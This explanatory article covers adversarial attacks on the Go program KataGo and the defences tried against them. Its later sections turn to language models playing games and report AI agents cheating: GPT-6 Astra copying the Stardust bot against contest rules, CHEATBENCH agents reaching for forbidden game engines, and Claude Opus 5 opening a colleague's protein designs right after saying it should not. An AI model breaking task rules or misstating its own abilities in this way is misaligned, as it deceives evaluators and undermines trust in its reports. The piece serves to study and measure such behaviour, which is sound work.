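An opponent can't use the two-stone attack in a real game, because it needs KataGo to waste a move too. Wang and colleagues object that the altered move list is also unrealistic, because it shows KataGo choosing a poor move on its previous turn. The two-stone attack is evidence that KataGo's judgement can depend on irrelevant details, but weaker evidence that an opponent could exploit this. The cyclic attack provides stronger evidence of that, because it starts from an empty board and uses only the attacker's own moves.

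### The dispute over "superhuman"

After Pelrine's games, some people argued against calling KataGo superhuman. Marcus reports that Stuart Russell, who co-authored the research, told the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". Marcus took the result as a sign that such systems may not be able to apply what they have learned to unfamiliar situations.

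*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* bases its argument on the match score. Chess players prepare with computers, and a player who wins with an idea the computer found still gets the win. Pelrine could not memorise a winning line for every position, so he had to understand the method and adapt it as he played.

A commenter replied that a computer had discovered the strategy, in a search that used 7% to 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The commenter doubted that someone who found a way to beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen by querying a simulation of him millions of times would really have beaten him. The author answered that only another elite player could exploit a flaw in Carlsen's play. The author's argument is stronger, because a program that plays Go at a novice's level can exploit KataGo's flaw.

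But unlike a human champion, KataGo was frozen and could not learn from a defeat. A champion who lost a huge group this way would presumably watch for it in the next game and be unlikely to lose to the same plan 14 times.

Wang and colleagues still call KataGo superhuman, based on its average-case performance. They estimate its rating with 512 visits at about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top-ranked human player. The estimate is based on ELF OpenGo's 20 wins against professionals, linked to KataGo through games between programs. It assumes that a program that beats a strong opponent will also beat everyone that opponent beats, but their own adversary is a counterexample. There was also little formal evidence from games against people. According to Lantz, in *go lives*, top professionals had played KataGo many times, but casually. The first serious match for substantial prize money was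 against Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player.

Even if the gap of more than 600 points is considerably overstated, KataGo very probably beats the best players when they play as they would against each other. Pelrine's wins are consistent with that, but they refute the claim that no person can beat it.

Both sides could agree on those facts and still disagree about how serious the flaw is. The post's author thought KataGo might have one or two faults that further training could remove, or that every repair might leave another for a new adversary to find. Wu had begun adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022.

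## KataGo after repair: what retesting found

The adversary that prompted Wu's repair had won 97% of its games against KataGo in 2022, but it never beat the repaired version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against the repaired KataGo and against Go programs with two other defences. Each defended program lost most of its games to at least one new adversary, usually through another form of the ring attack.

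The team included several of the researchers who had found the original weakness. They used the same training method and, in the main tests, the same 600 visits per move for each adversary.

### Training from known attack positions

Large rings are rare in self-play, so Wu added them to KataGo's training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games began from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. The results corrected KataGo's estimates, as in any other self-play game. Go players online found more ring positions that KataGo misjudged, and adding these raised the share of such games to a few tenths of a percent.

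The first retest came within months. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their original adversary by continuing its training against the repaired KataGo. The adversary then won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned one adversary against a series of later KataGo networks, released between August and December 2023. They called it the continuous adversary because they kept updating its target. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the continuous adversary's games to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained the big adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. The table also includes an adversary, described below, that does not use rings.

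| KataGo network | Adversary | Trained to beat this network? | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Continuous | Yes | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | Yes | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | Yes | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Continuous | No | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Gift | No | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Big | Yes | 4,096 | 75% |
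| May 2024 | Big | Yes | 65,536 | 56% |

The paper's introduction also reports that fine-tuning raised the original adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computing as the defence. It does not specify the network or search size. The computing figures in Tseng and colleagues' appendix are consistent with the big adversary playing the May 2024 network. Turning the original adversary into the big one took 1,448 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor), which is 7.9% of the roughly 18,412 that KataGo's training took from the start of the repair to May 2024. If this is the right pair, the 92% must come from a search smaller than 4,096 visits, because the big adversary won 75% at that size.

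The 8% figure understates how much compute the attack took relative to the repair. The 18,412 GPU-days cover all of KataGo's training in that period, and only a few tenths of a percent of the games started from attack positions. The rest was ordinary training that would have happened anyway, so the repair itself probably took much less compute than the attack that defeated it.

### The gift attack

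Fine-tuning an adversary that already attacks rings is likely to produce another ring attack. To find a different kind of attack, the researchers started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. In total, its training used 6% as much compute as the network's. This adversary won by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing.

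The attack depends on superko, a rule against repeating any earlier arrangement of the whole board:

1. KataGo has a single stone inside the adversary's dead group. It adds a second stone beside the first, although the adversary can capture both.
2. The adversary captures the two stones by playing one of its own.
3. KataGo would now like to capture that stone. But this would leave one KataGo stone exactly where it stood before step 1, so superko forbids the move.
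4. The adversary uses its next turn to complete a second eye. Its dead group is now alive, and KataGo loses the territory it had expected to gain there.

KataGo's mistake is hard to explain. It had trained with superko, and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. Even without the rule, the exchange would only return that part of the board to its earlier state. A person can avoid the trap by not adding the second stone. (Some versions of superko also take account of whose turn it is, and would allow the recapture. Like the pass attack, this one therefore depends partly on the rules in use.)

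By move 24 of a sample game in FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at 98%. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when doing so was harmless, and kept making similar offers. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, so another offer there would save the adversary's group. KataGo made that offer at move 344. It still seemed to be ahead, but at move 366 it repeated the mistake on the left side and lost the lead.

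Pelrine studied the adversary's games and reproduced the attack without a computer's help. He prepared three places where KataGo might offer a gift. He refused the first offer, at move 177, because KataGo was threatening to capture four of his stones. He also left KataGo as few other threats as possible, because answering one would change the board and make the recapture legal. KataGo gave him a group at move 193 and a larger one at move 215, and resigned soon after.

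KataGo was using one visit per move in that game, so it was hardly searching. Pelrine tried several times at 256 and 512 visits and set up the right shapes, but KataGo never offered the stones. He and his colleagues think the attack needs a delicate balance, in which KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't search that area enough to find the reply. The adversary can achieve this at 512 visits, but its win rate falls sharply above about 1,024. The gift attack is therefore good evidence of a second blind spot in the network, but not of a practical way to beat KataGo at full strength.

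### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method relies on people to supply the positions. For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues automated the process:

1. They began with the June 2022 KataGo network and the adversary that had beaten it.
2. They continued training the network, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest in self-play. They stopped when its win rate levelled off.
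3. They froze the improved network and continued training the adversary against it, until the adversary won most games at a chosen search size or had used up its computing budget.
4. They repeated the second and third steps until they had done nine rounds. No network trained against the ninth adversary, which the researchers kept as a test.

In each round, the network soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training against. The final network also beat all the earlier adversaries, including the original one. But the ninth adversary beat it in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. (The introduction gives 90%, again without a search size.) Training the ninth adversary and all its predecessors took 26% as much computing as training the final network.

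All nine adversaries attacked rings. They varied the ring's size, its position and especially the stones inside it, with some using a large inner group and others a very small one. These differences barely matter to a person, who can usually save the ring by capturing the inner stones in time, but KataGo's network had to learn many of the variations separately. The final network still misjudged new rings after training on rings in thousands of games, which makes it harder to argue, as one could in 2022, that KataGo had seen too few of them.

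The researchers also trained two adversaries without having them play any of the intermediate networks, as an outside attacker would have to. One won 81% of its games against the final network at 512 visits, after less than 5% as much training as the network. It first gets KataGo to build a ring containing several bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap. A bamboo joint is normally secure because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to cut one of the joints. KataGo connects it, as a player normally would, but this fills the ring's second-to-last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

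*Iterated adversarial training*, FAR AI's page on this defence, reports that the bamboo-joint adversary's win rate dropped to 4% at 4,096 visits. The other independent adversary's win rate fell similarly, from 91% at 512 visits to 5% at 4,096. The ninth adversary, however, still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, so deep search did not make the repair reliable, though a tester who had only the first two results might have concluded that it did.

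### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

The third defence tested Wu's suggestion that a convolutional network counts some of a ring's liberties twice. *Vision transformer*, another FAR AI page, notes that five other Go programs vulnerable to the attack also use convolutional networks. If convolution were the cause, a different design might remove the weakness.

A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, here two points by two, and each layer can combine information from patches anywhere on the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch through self-play, which took 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it reaches the level of the best human players at about 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals. In the game it lost, it misplayed a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger, and its opponent agreed to avoid that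 opening in the next game.

Early versions of KataGo also misplayed the Flying Dagger, until Wu added positions from it to the training. The transformer did not train on those positions. Hand-written positions can therefore work well for repairing a fault in a particular opening. But a ring can form in many places and with many different stones inside it, so a set of examples covers much less of the problem.

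The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, although neither program had trained against the other. That rate is low, but it is notable because a beginner can beat this adversary. After fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits with a ring attack, and found this easier than attacking the repaired KataGo.

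The fine-tuning took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the compute used to train the transformer. Including the original adversary's training brings the total to nearly five times the transformer's. The result shows that replacing the convolutional network is not enough to remove the weakness, but it is not evidence that a transformer can be attacked with little compute.

The researchers also built a small ring position on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, it judged the original position correctly. The transformer's network seems to have the same kind of weakness as KataGo's, but more search can correct the error in a simple case.

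Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, and suspect self-play. An agent that plays only copies of itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in nearly all its own games but fails on rings. This fits Wu's other point that self-play contains too few rings. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design could be robust. They mention that a separate group tested a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer on known ring positions, and found it more robust than a convolutional network but still vulnerable.

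### Why a repaired agent needs a new adversary

The results for the May 2024 network show that an old test can be misleading. The gift adversary, which had won 91% of its games against the previous network, lost all 200 games against this one at 512 visits. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its true win rate is 1.5%. That bound applies only to the gift adversary; the big adversary won 75% of its games against the same network, even when the network used eight times as much search.

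A test that reuses a known attack mainly measures whether training covered that attack. DeepMind's check that a newer AlphaGo could answer Lee's move 78 had the same limitation. Training on one attack can help against others. The network from the nine rounds lost only about 5% of its games to the continuous adversary, which it had not been trained against. But measuring how well the repaired agent is protected requires an attack designed for it.

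The same pattern occurs outside Go. *Position* (2025) describes a cycle in machine-learning security in which developers defend against a specific attack and researchers then find another that gets past the defence. For example, after developers trained models to resist one-step attacks, researchers devised attacks with several steps. An attacker needs only one method that the defence does not cover.

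A new attack can also fail against a network that is still vulnerable. In rounds five, six and eight, the adversaries did poorly once the network used 16 or more search visits. If the researchers had stopped after one of those rounds, they might have reported a success. The ninth adversary later beat all those networks, even when they used large searches, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on a poor strategy. The original adversary had also been slow to find a method that worked.

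An attack trained against one network can also fail to expose a weakness in another. The gift adversary won no games against the 2022 KataGo network, even when KataGo had only four visits. Yet Wu found that older networks misjudged the same kind of position. The adversary had learned to set up that position against one network and could not do so against another.

For a convincing retest, testers would have to freeze the repaired agent and train several new adversaries against it from different starting points. They would also have to report how much computing each adversary used and how its win rate changed as the agent searched more. If none succeeded, this would show only that these methods found no reliable attack with that amount of computing.

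### How much harder the attacks became

The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. The original adversary won 72% of its games against the 2022 network at 10 million visits. No new adversary won as often against the repaired KataGo networks at 65,536 visits, a far smaller search. The continuous adversary also built nearly the same shape inside every ring, which Tseng and colleagues take as a sign that fewer variations still worked.

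These comparisons don't measure the effect of the repair alone, because the KataGo networks of 2023 and 2024 also had a newer design and additional ordinary training. The nine-round experiment is a better comparison, since it began with the 2022 network and kept the same design. Its best adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits, compared with 97% for the original adversary before the repair. The repair also made the network weaker in ordinary games, where the 2022 network beat it 66% of the time at 4,096 visits.

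*Beyond the Board* (2024), FAR AI's blog post about the research, reports that the new attacks took more computing to find than an attack on an undefended KataGo. The difference is clearest when KataGo searches deeply. The bamboo-joint adversary stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days and won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. At 256 visits, however, it won over 60% after 500 GPU-days, less computing than the original adversary needed to beat the undefended network.

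The amount of training one attack needs is also a poor guide to how much the next will need. The continuous adversary needed 1,098 GPU-days of further training to attack the December 2023 network. The big adversary started from the same point and needed only 293 to attack the May 2024 network, which had trained on more attack positions. It also won 35% of its games against the December network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the continuous adversary. The researchers suspect that the continuous adversary had a slow training schedule and happened to settle on a shape that was hard to improve. A successful attack therefore shows how much training is enough to beat a program, but another attack may need less.

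Search protected KataGo better against some attacks than others. For the gift attack, KataGo needs to look only a few moves ahead, so the difficulty seems to be searching the right part of the board. In a ring attack, the decisive mistake can come many more moves before the loss. A reader who commented on *Beyond the Board* thought instead that the gift and bamboo-joint attacks looked like a horizon problem, in which the loss lies too far ahead for the network to notice. That would explain why deeper search helps.

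Pelrine's games give a rough idea of how the repair affected human opponents. Before the repair, he had won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot. After it, he needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce the continuous adversary's attack on the December 2023 network at 512 visits. In the game he won, his last move before KataGo's decisive mistake was a valuable capture of other stones, which may have drawn KataGo's search away from the danger to the ring. He then tried the big adversary's method against the same network at 4,096 visits and succeeded on his third attempt.

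Tseng and colleagues also propose calling a Go program "human robust" if it never loses a game that an ordinary player could have saved by taking over at the right moments. This standard does not depend on the amount of computing used. None of the defended programs met this standard, because an amateur could stop all the attacks with simple moves. Someone has to identify the right moments, though, which may be difficult during a game.

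The researchers still see a possible route to a reliable repair. FAR AI calls defending against any one fixed attack "quick and easy". In the nine rounds, training the networks took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. If finding attacks took less computation, a program could train on many more of them. The researchers also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, or letting the program keep learning while attackers study it. They did not test these ideas.

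### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed considerably since these tests. Its developers had already begun releasing larger networks in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because adapting their software required extra work. KataGo's update list includes a new network announced on 22 March 2026, which a contributor called hzy trained mostly on the project's public data, and a larger one announced on 8 April. The April network was still the newest on the list in July, and KataGo's developers are using it to generate self-play games. According to its name, it has 40 blocks of layers with 768 channels each, compared with 18 blocks and 384 channels for the May 2024 network. The announcements describe both new networks as strong but mention no tests against adversaries.

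The software that runs the networks has changed as well. KataGo version 1.16.4, from October 2025, mainly added bug fixes and an experimental store of evaluations. Version 1.16.5, from May 2026, brought more bug fixes and better support for Apple computers. By August, KaTrain, a Go program that uses KataGo as its engine, had reached version 1.18.1. Updating the software does not by itself retrain the network, so a tester has to record both the software version and the network.

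No one appears to have trained a new adversary against the 2026 networks and published the results. No published defence for a full-strength Go program appears to have withstood this kind of test either. If KataGo's training still includes the known attack positions, the new networks will probably beat the adversaries of 2022 to 2024. But the May 2024 network also beat the older adversaries it faced, and Tseng and colleagues needed only 293 more GPU-days to train an adversary that could defeat it.

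## Language models as game players: failures an opponent may not see

A frozen KataGo network can affect a game only through its moves, so the game record contains everything its opponent has to deal with. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are neural networks trained to write text and computer code. They may have other options, because developers often give them tools for running programs, reading files and using the internet. A model with these tools can choose a move itself, write a program that plays, or consult a program that somebody else wrote, and the moves may not reveal which it did.

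### Moves written as text

A language model without tools writes its move in chess notation, such as Nf3 for moving a knight to f3. AlphaZero's search considers only legal moves, but a model writing text can name a square that its knight can't reach. The organisers then have to decide whether the model loses the game or may try again.

Suppose a model writes an illegal move 1% of the time and makes 40 moves in a game. The chance of at least one illegal move is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If one illegal move forfeits the game, the model loses about a third of its games this way, however well it plays otherwise. If it gets a second attempt at each move, and the two attempts are independent, it forfeits only about 0.4% of games. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without the organisers' rule on illegal moves and the number of moves rejected.

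Results also vary between runs, because language models usually generate text by random sampling. A repeated test of a commercial model over the internet may not even involve the same player, because the tester doesn't have the weights and the company may change the model. Someone testing KataGo can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the network and recording its settings.

### Checking a model against itself

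Unlike most of the tests described so far, a consistency check doesn't require an opponent who can beat the program or a method of finding the right move. The tester gives the program two positions that must have the same value and compares its answers. If the program rates White a pawn ahead in one and two pawns behind in the other, at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

In 2023 Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a learned program in the AlphaZero line, and on Stockfish. They used four checks:

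- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the value of the position.
- A position without pawns or castling rights should keep its value when the tester rotates or reflects the board.
- Swapping the two sides' pieces should give the same value with the colours exchanged.
- The value should change little after the program's own recommended move.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that both programs failed all four. It also describes work on Stockfish alone, in which Méndez and colleagues found inconsistencies across more than 40,000 positions. Martin and colleagues reproduced these but found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched more deeply. For each position, the differences disappeared beyond a certain depth.

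Hu and colleagues applied some of the same checks to six language models of late 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 Turbo and DeepSeek Chat. Most of these have newer successors. Each model had to evaluate positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, from White's point of view. The seven test sets had 500 items each, and Stockfish 16.1 was the reference.

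For a colour swap, the two scores should have equal size and opposite signs, so the researchers measured the gap

Δ = |E(P) + E(P′)|

Here E(P) is the score for the original position and E(P′) the score after the swap. The gap is zero if a model answers +25 and then −25, and 50 if it answers +25 both times. In other tests, the researchers reflected the board from left to right, or described the same pieces in English instead of the compact code that chess software uses for a position. They also tested whether a model changes its answer when it should, using pairs of positions one move apart whose codes look almost identical but whose values differ by at least 80 centipawns.

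The models did worst when Hu and colleagues rotated the board by half a turn. Without pawns, which can move in only one direction, this is like looking at the board from the opposite side. No model scored the original and rotated positions within 300 centipawns (three pawns) of each other in more than 10.6% of the 500 pairs. Many of these failures occurred because the models declared legal rotated positions illegal. One model gave ordinary scores to both positions in only 32 pairs, so even perfect agreement on those pairs would have passed only 6.4% of the test. Another gave ordinary scores to both positions in 366 pairs. At most 53 pairs could have been within the margin, so at least 85% of those 366 were more than three pawns apart.

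The researchers created the positions they rotated by making random moves from the start of a game and then removing all the pawns, so a model may be more consistent on endgames like those that people play. Castling was also possible in some of the original positions but not in their rotations, so the researchers kept only pairs that Stockfish rated almost equally.

On the other four transformations, GPT-5.1 was the most consistent, with an average error of 186 centipawns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to Stockfish's scores, but its error was 330 centipawns, more than the value of a bishop. The rankings for consistency and accuracy were the same except that these two models swapped places. This suggests that consistency could help to compare programs when no reliable reference exists, though only six models were tested. The models were also unreliable at recognising positions that really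 were illegal, with the best rejecting 96.0% of them and the worst 44.2%.

The errors above don't show how well a model with tools would play, because evaluating a position once is different from playing a game with time to search. Hu and colleagues cite work by Schultz and colleagues in which a language model combined with search reached grandmaster level at chess.

Passing a consistency check doesn't make a program accurate either. A program that rates every position as equal would pass the rotation, reflection and colour-swap tests. The tests could also miss KataGo's blind spot, because a network that rates a ring of stones as safe may rate its mirror image the same way. A tester would need a different pair of positions, such as the two that Wang and colleagues made by changing one stone to break the ring.

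### The StarCraft program that GPT-6 Astra copied

Some contests ask language models to write a program, or bot, that plays the game. Like a classical program, the bot follows rules in code that a person can read, but the model can keep rewriting it. In *CodeClash* (2025), the models edit their code at the start of each round, their bots play, and the models receive the game logs before the next round. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not win a single round against a bot written by a human expert. In *LLM Skirmish*, a similar contest in a strategy game, Claude Opus 4.5 won 85% of its games, but its opponents were bots written by other models.

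Kai McPheeters runs StarSkirmish, a contest in which language models write bots for StarCraft: Brood War, an older game than the one AlphaStar played. Clubic's French news report *GPT-6 Astra a tenté de tricher à StarCraft* places GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 almost level at the top of the models' table. Neither had matched Stardust, a bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen wrote in 2020 and whose performance defines a score of 100.

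On 2 October 2026 McPheeters wrote on X that Astra had "just cheated by downloading a copy of Stardust", a post that La Nación's *Pusieron a un bot de GPT-6 Astra a jugar al StarCraft* (2026) reproduces. He then restored Astra's earlier code so that the copied program would not contaminate it, and let the model continue.

The news reports differ on the conditions. According to Clubic, each model had an hour to write its bot. Playtech's Romanian report, *GPT-6 Astra nu a reușit să bată oamenii la StarCraft*, places the incident in Hillclimb, a longer version with no such limit, in which the models work up through five levels of opponents. Bauer, in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot*, also names Hillclimb and adds that the models could practise against established bots, but that the rules expressly forbade them to read those bots' source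 code. If he is right, Astra broke a stated rule.

Accounts also differ on how Astra used the copy. Clubic reports that Stardust fought in place of Astra's bot, while Bauer writes that Astra built Stardust's code into its own work. A record of the files and of which version played each game would settle the question.

The claim about motive came from observers. McPheeters wrote that Astra "got frustrated" against stronger opponents, and Rod Breslau, a journalist following the games, gave the same explanation. Slashdot's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026), repeats it. Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, adds "of course" in his headline, as if cheating were in the model's character. The observers report seeing a series of losses followed by a download. *Модель GPT-6 Astra скачала чужого бота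 во время турнира StarCraft* (2026) points out that this sequence does not prove emotion or an intention to break the rules.

Astra's losses may well have prompted the download, since a model told to improve its results has reason to try something else when its bot keeps losing. But the order of events doesn't show whether the model had considered the ban on reading source code. People have copied StarCraft bots too. Stardust's licence, which Bauer quotes, forbids entering a modified copy in a competition without Nielsen's written permission. Nielsen added the condition because barely changed copies of his previous bot had flooded tournaments in 2018.

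Hours after restoring the old code, McPheeters reported that Astra's own bot was beating high-level opponents. On 4 October he announced games against Pluto, another bot written by people. According to Slashdot, he asked that day whether Astra could avoid going 0–1000, and answered "no" two hours later. If this means Astra lost 1,000 straight games to Pluto, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on its chance of winning a game. That bound would not hold if both bots repeat their moves, because they would then have played much the same game many times.

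### How often models look for outside help

We can't tell from a single incident how common such behaviour is. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured it by giving nine agents repeated chances to cheat. An agent here is a language model plus the tools and software it uses to carry out a task. In two of the tasks, the agent had to win a game of chess or Go from a favourable position against another model. The instructions implied that the agent should do its own thinking, but the files it could see contained a clue that a game engine was available. Trying to use the engine counted as cheating, even if the attempt failed, but noticing the clue did not.

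The table gives the results for eight of the nine agents:

| Agent | Board games | Average of all ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

The board-game figures are the share of attempts at the task in which the agent tried to cheat, so they don't measure how well it plays. They also show how much the same agent can vary from one run to the next. If Astra does this in a quarter of its games, independently, a tester who examines one game has a 75% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Examining five games would reveal at least one attempt about 76% of the time. For Fable 5.1, with a rate of 2%, it would take about 150 games to have a 95% chance of seeing one. (The published rates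 combine chess and Go, and an agent may behave differently in the two.)

A low cheating rate on the board games is also a poor predictor of cheating in other work. Fable 5.1 cheated in 100% of the tasks that involved preparing documents for clients. Phan and colleagues accept that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

How often agents cheated depended heavily on the wording of the task. In an earlier chess test, Valentine asked agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". When Phan and colleagues asked them instead to demonstrate their "chess ability with other players", cheating fell sharply. A person asked to beat the best algorithms might reasonably think that using one was allowed, so some of the cheating recorded in the earlier test may have been a misunderstanding. Misunderstanding is a weaker explanation for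 the remaining cheating, because explicit reminders to work independently or not to cheat often reduced the rates across the benchmark but did not reliably prevent cheating, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often after one of them.

### What the opponent can see

A strong player might notice an illegal move, a blunder, or a sudden improvement halfway through a game, and an expert on StarCraft bots might recognise Stardust's style. But opponents can't see a move that the organisers' software rejected before it reached the board, or a failed attempt to use an engine. In CheatBench's games, even a successful attempt might look ordinary, because the agent starts with the better position and an opponent would expect it to play good moves.

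A player can also suspect help where there was none, as Kasparov did in 1997 over a move that Deep Blue's log can explain.

For a language model, the equivalent log has to cover more than the search. A tester would need:

- the full instructions and rules, word for word, since one sentence can change the result;
- the model's version and settings, including how much reasoning it may do before answering;
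- every reply, including illegal moves and second attempts;
- every command, file access and network request, with its time;
- the exact code that played each game, if the model wrote a bot;
- every run, including those that the organisers stopped or restarted.

The model's own account of its work can't replace these records. In another CheatBench task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for an assessment. It wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs because using them would misrepresent its abilities, but it opened the file containing them with its next command.
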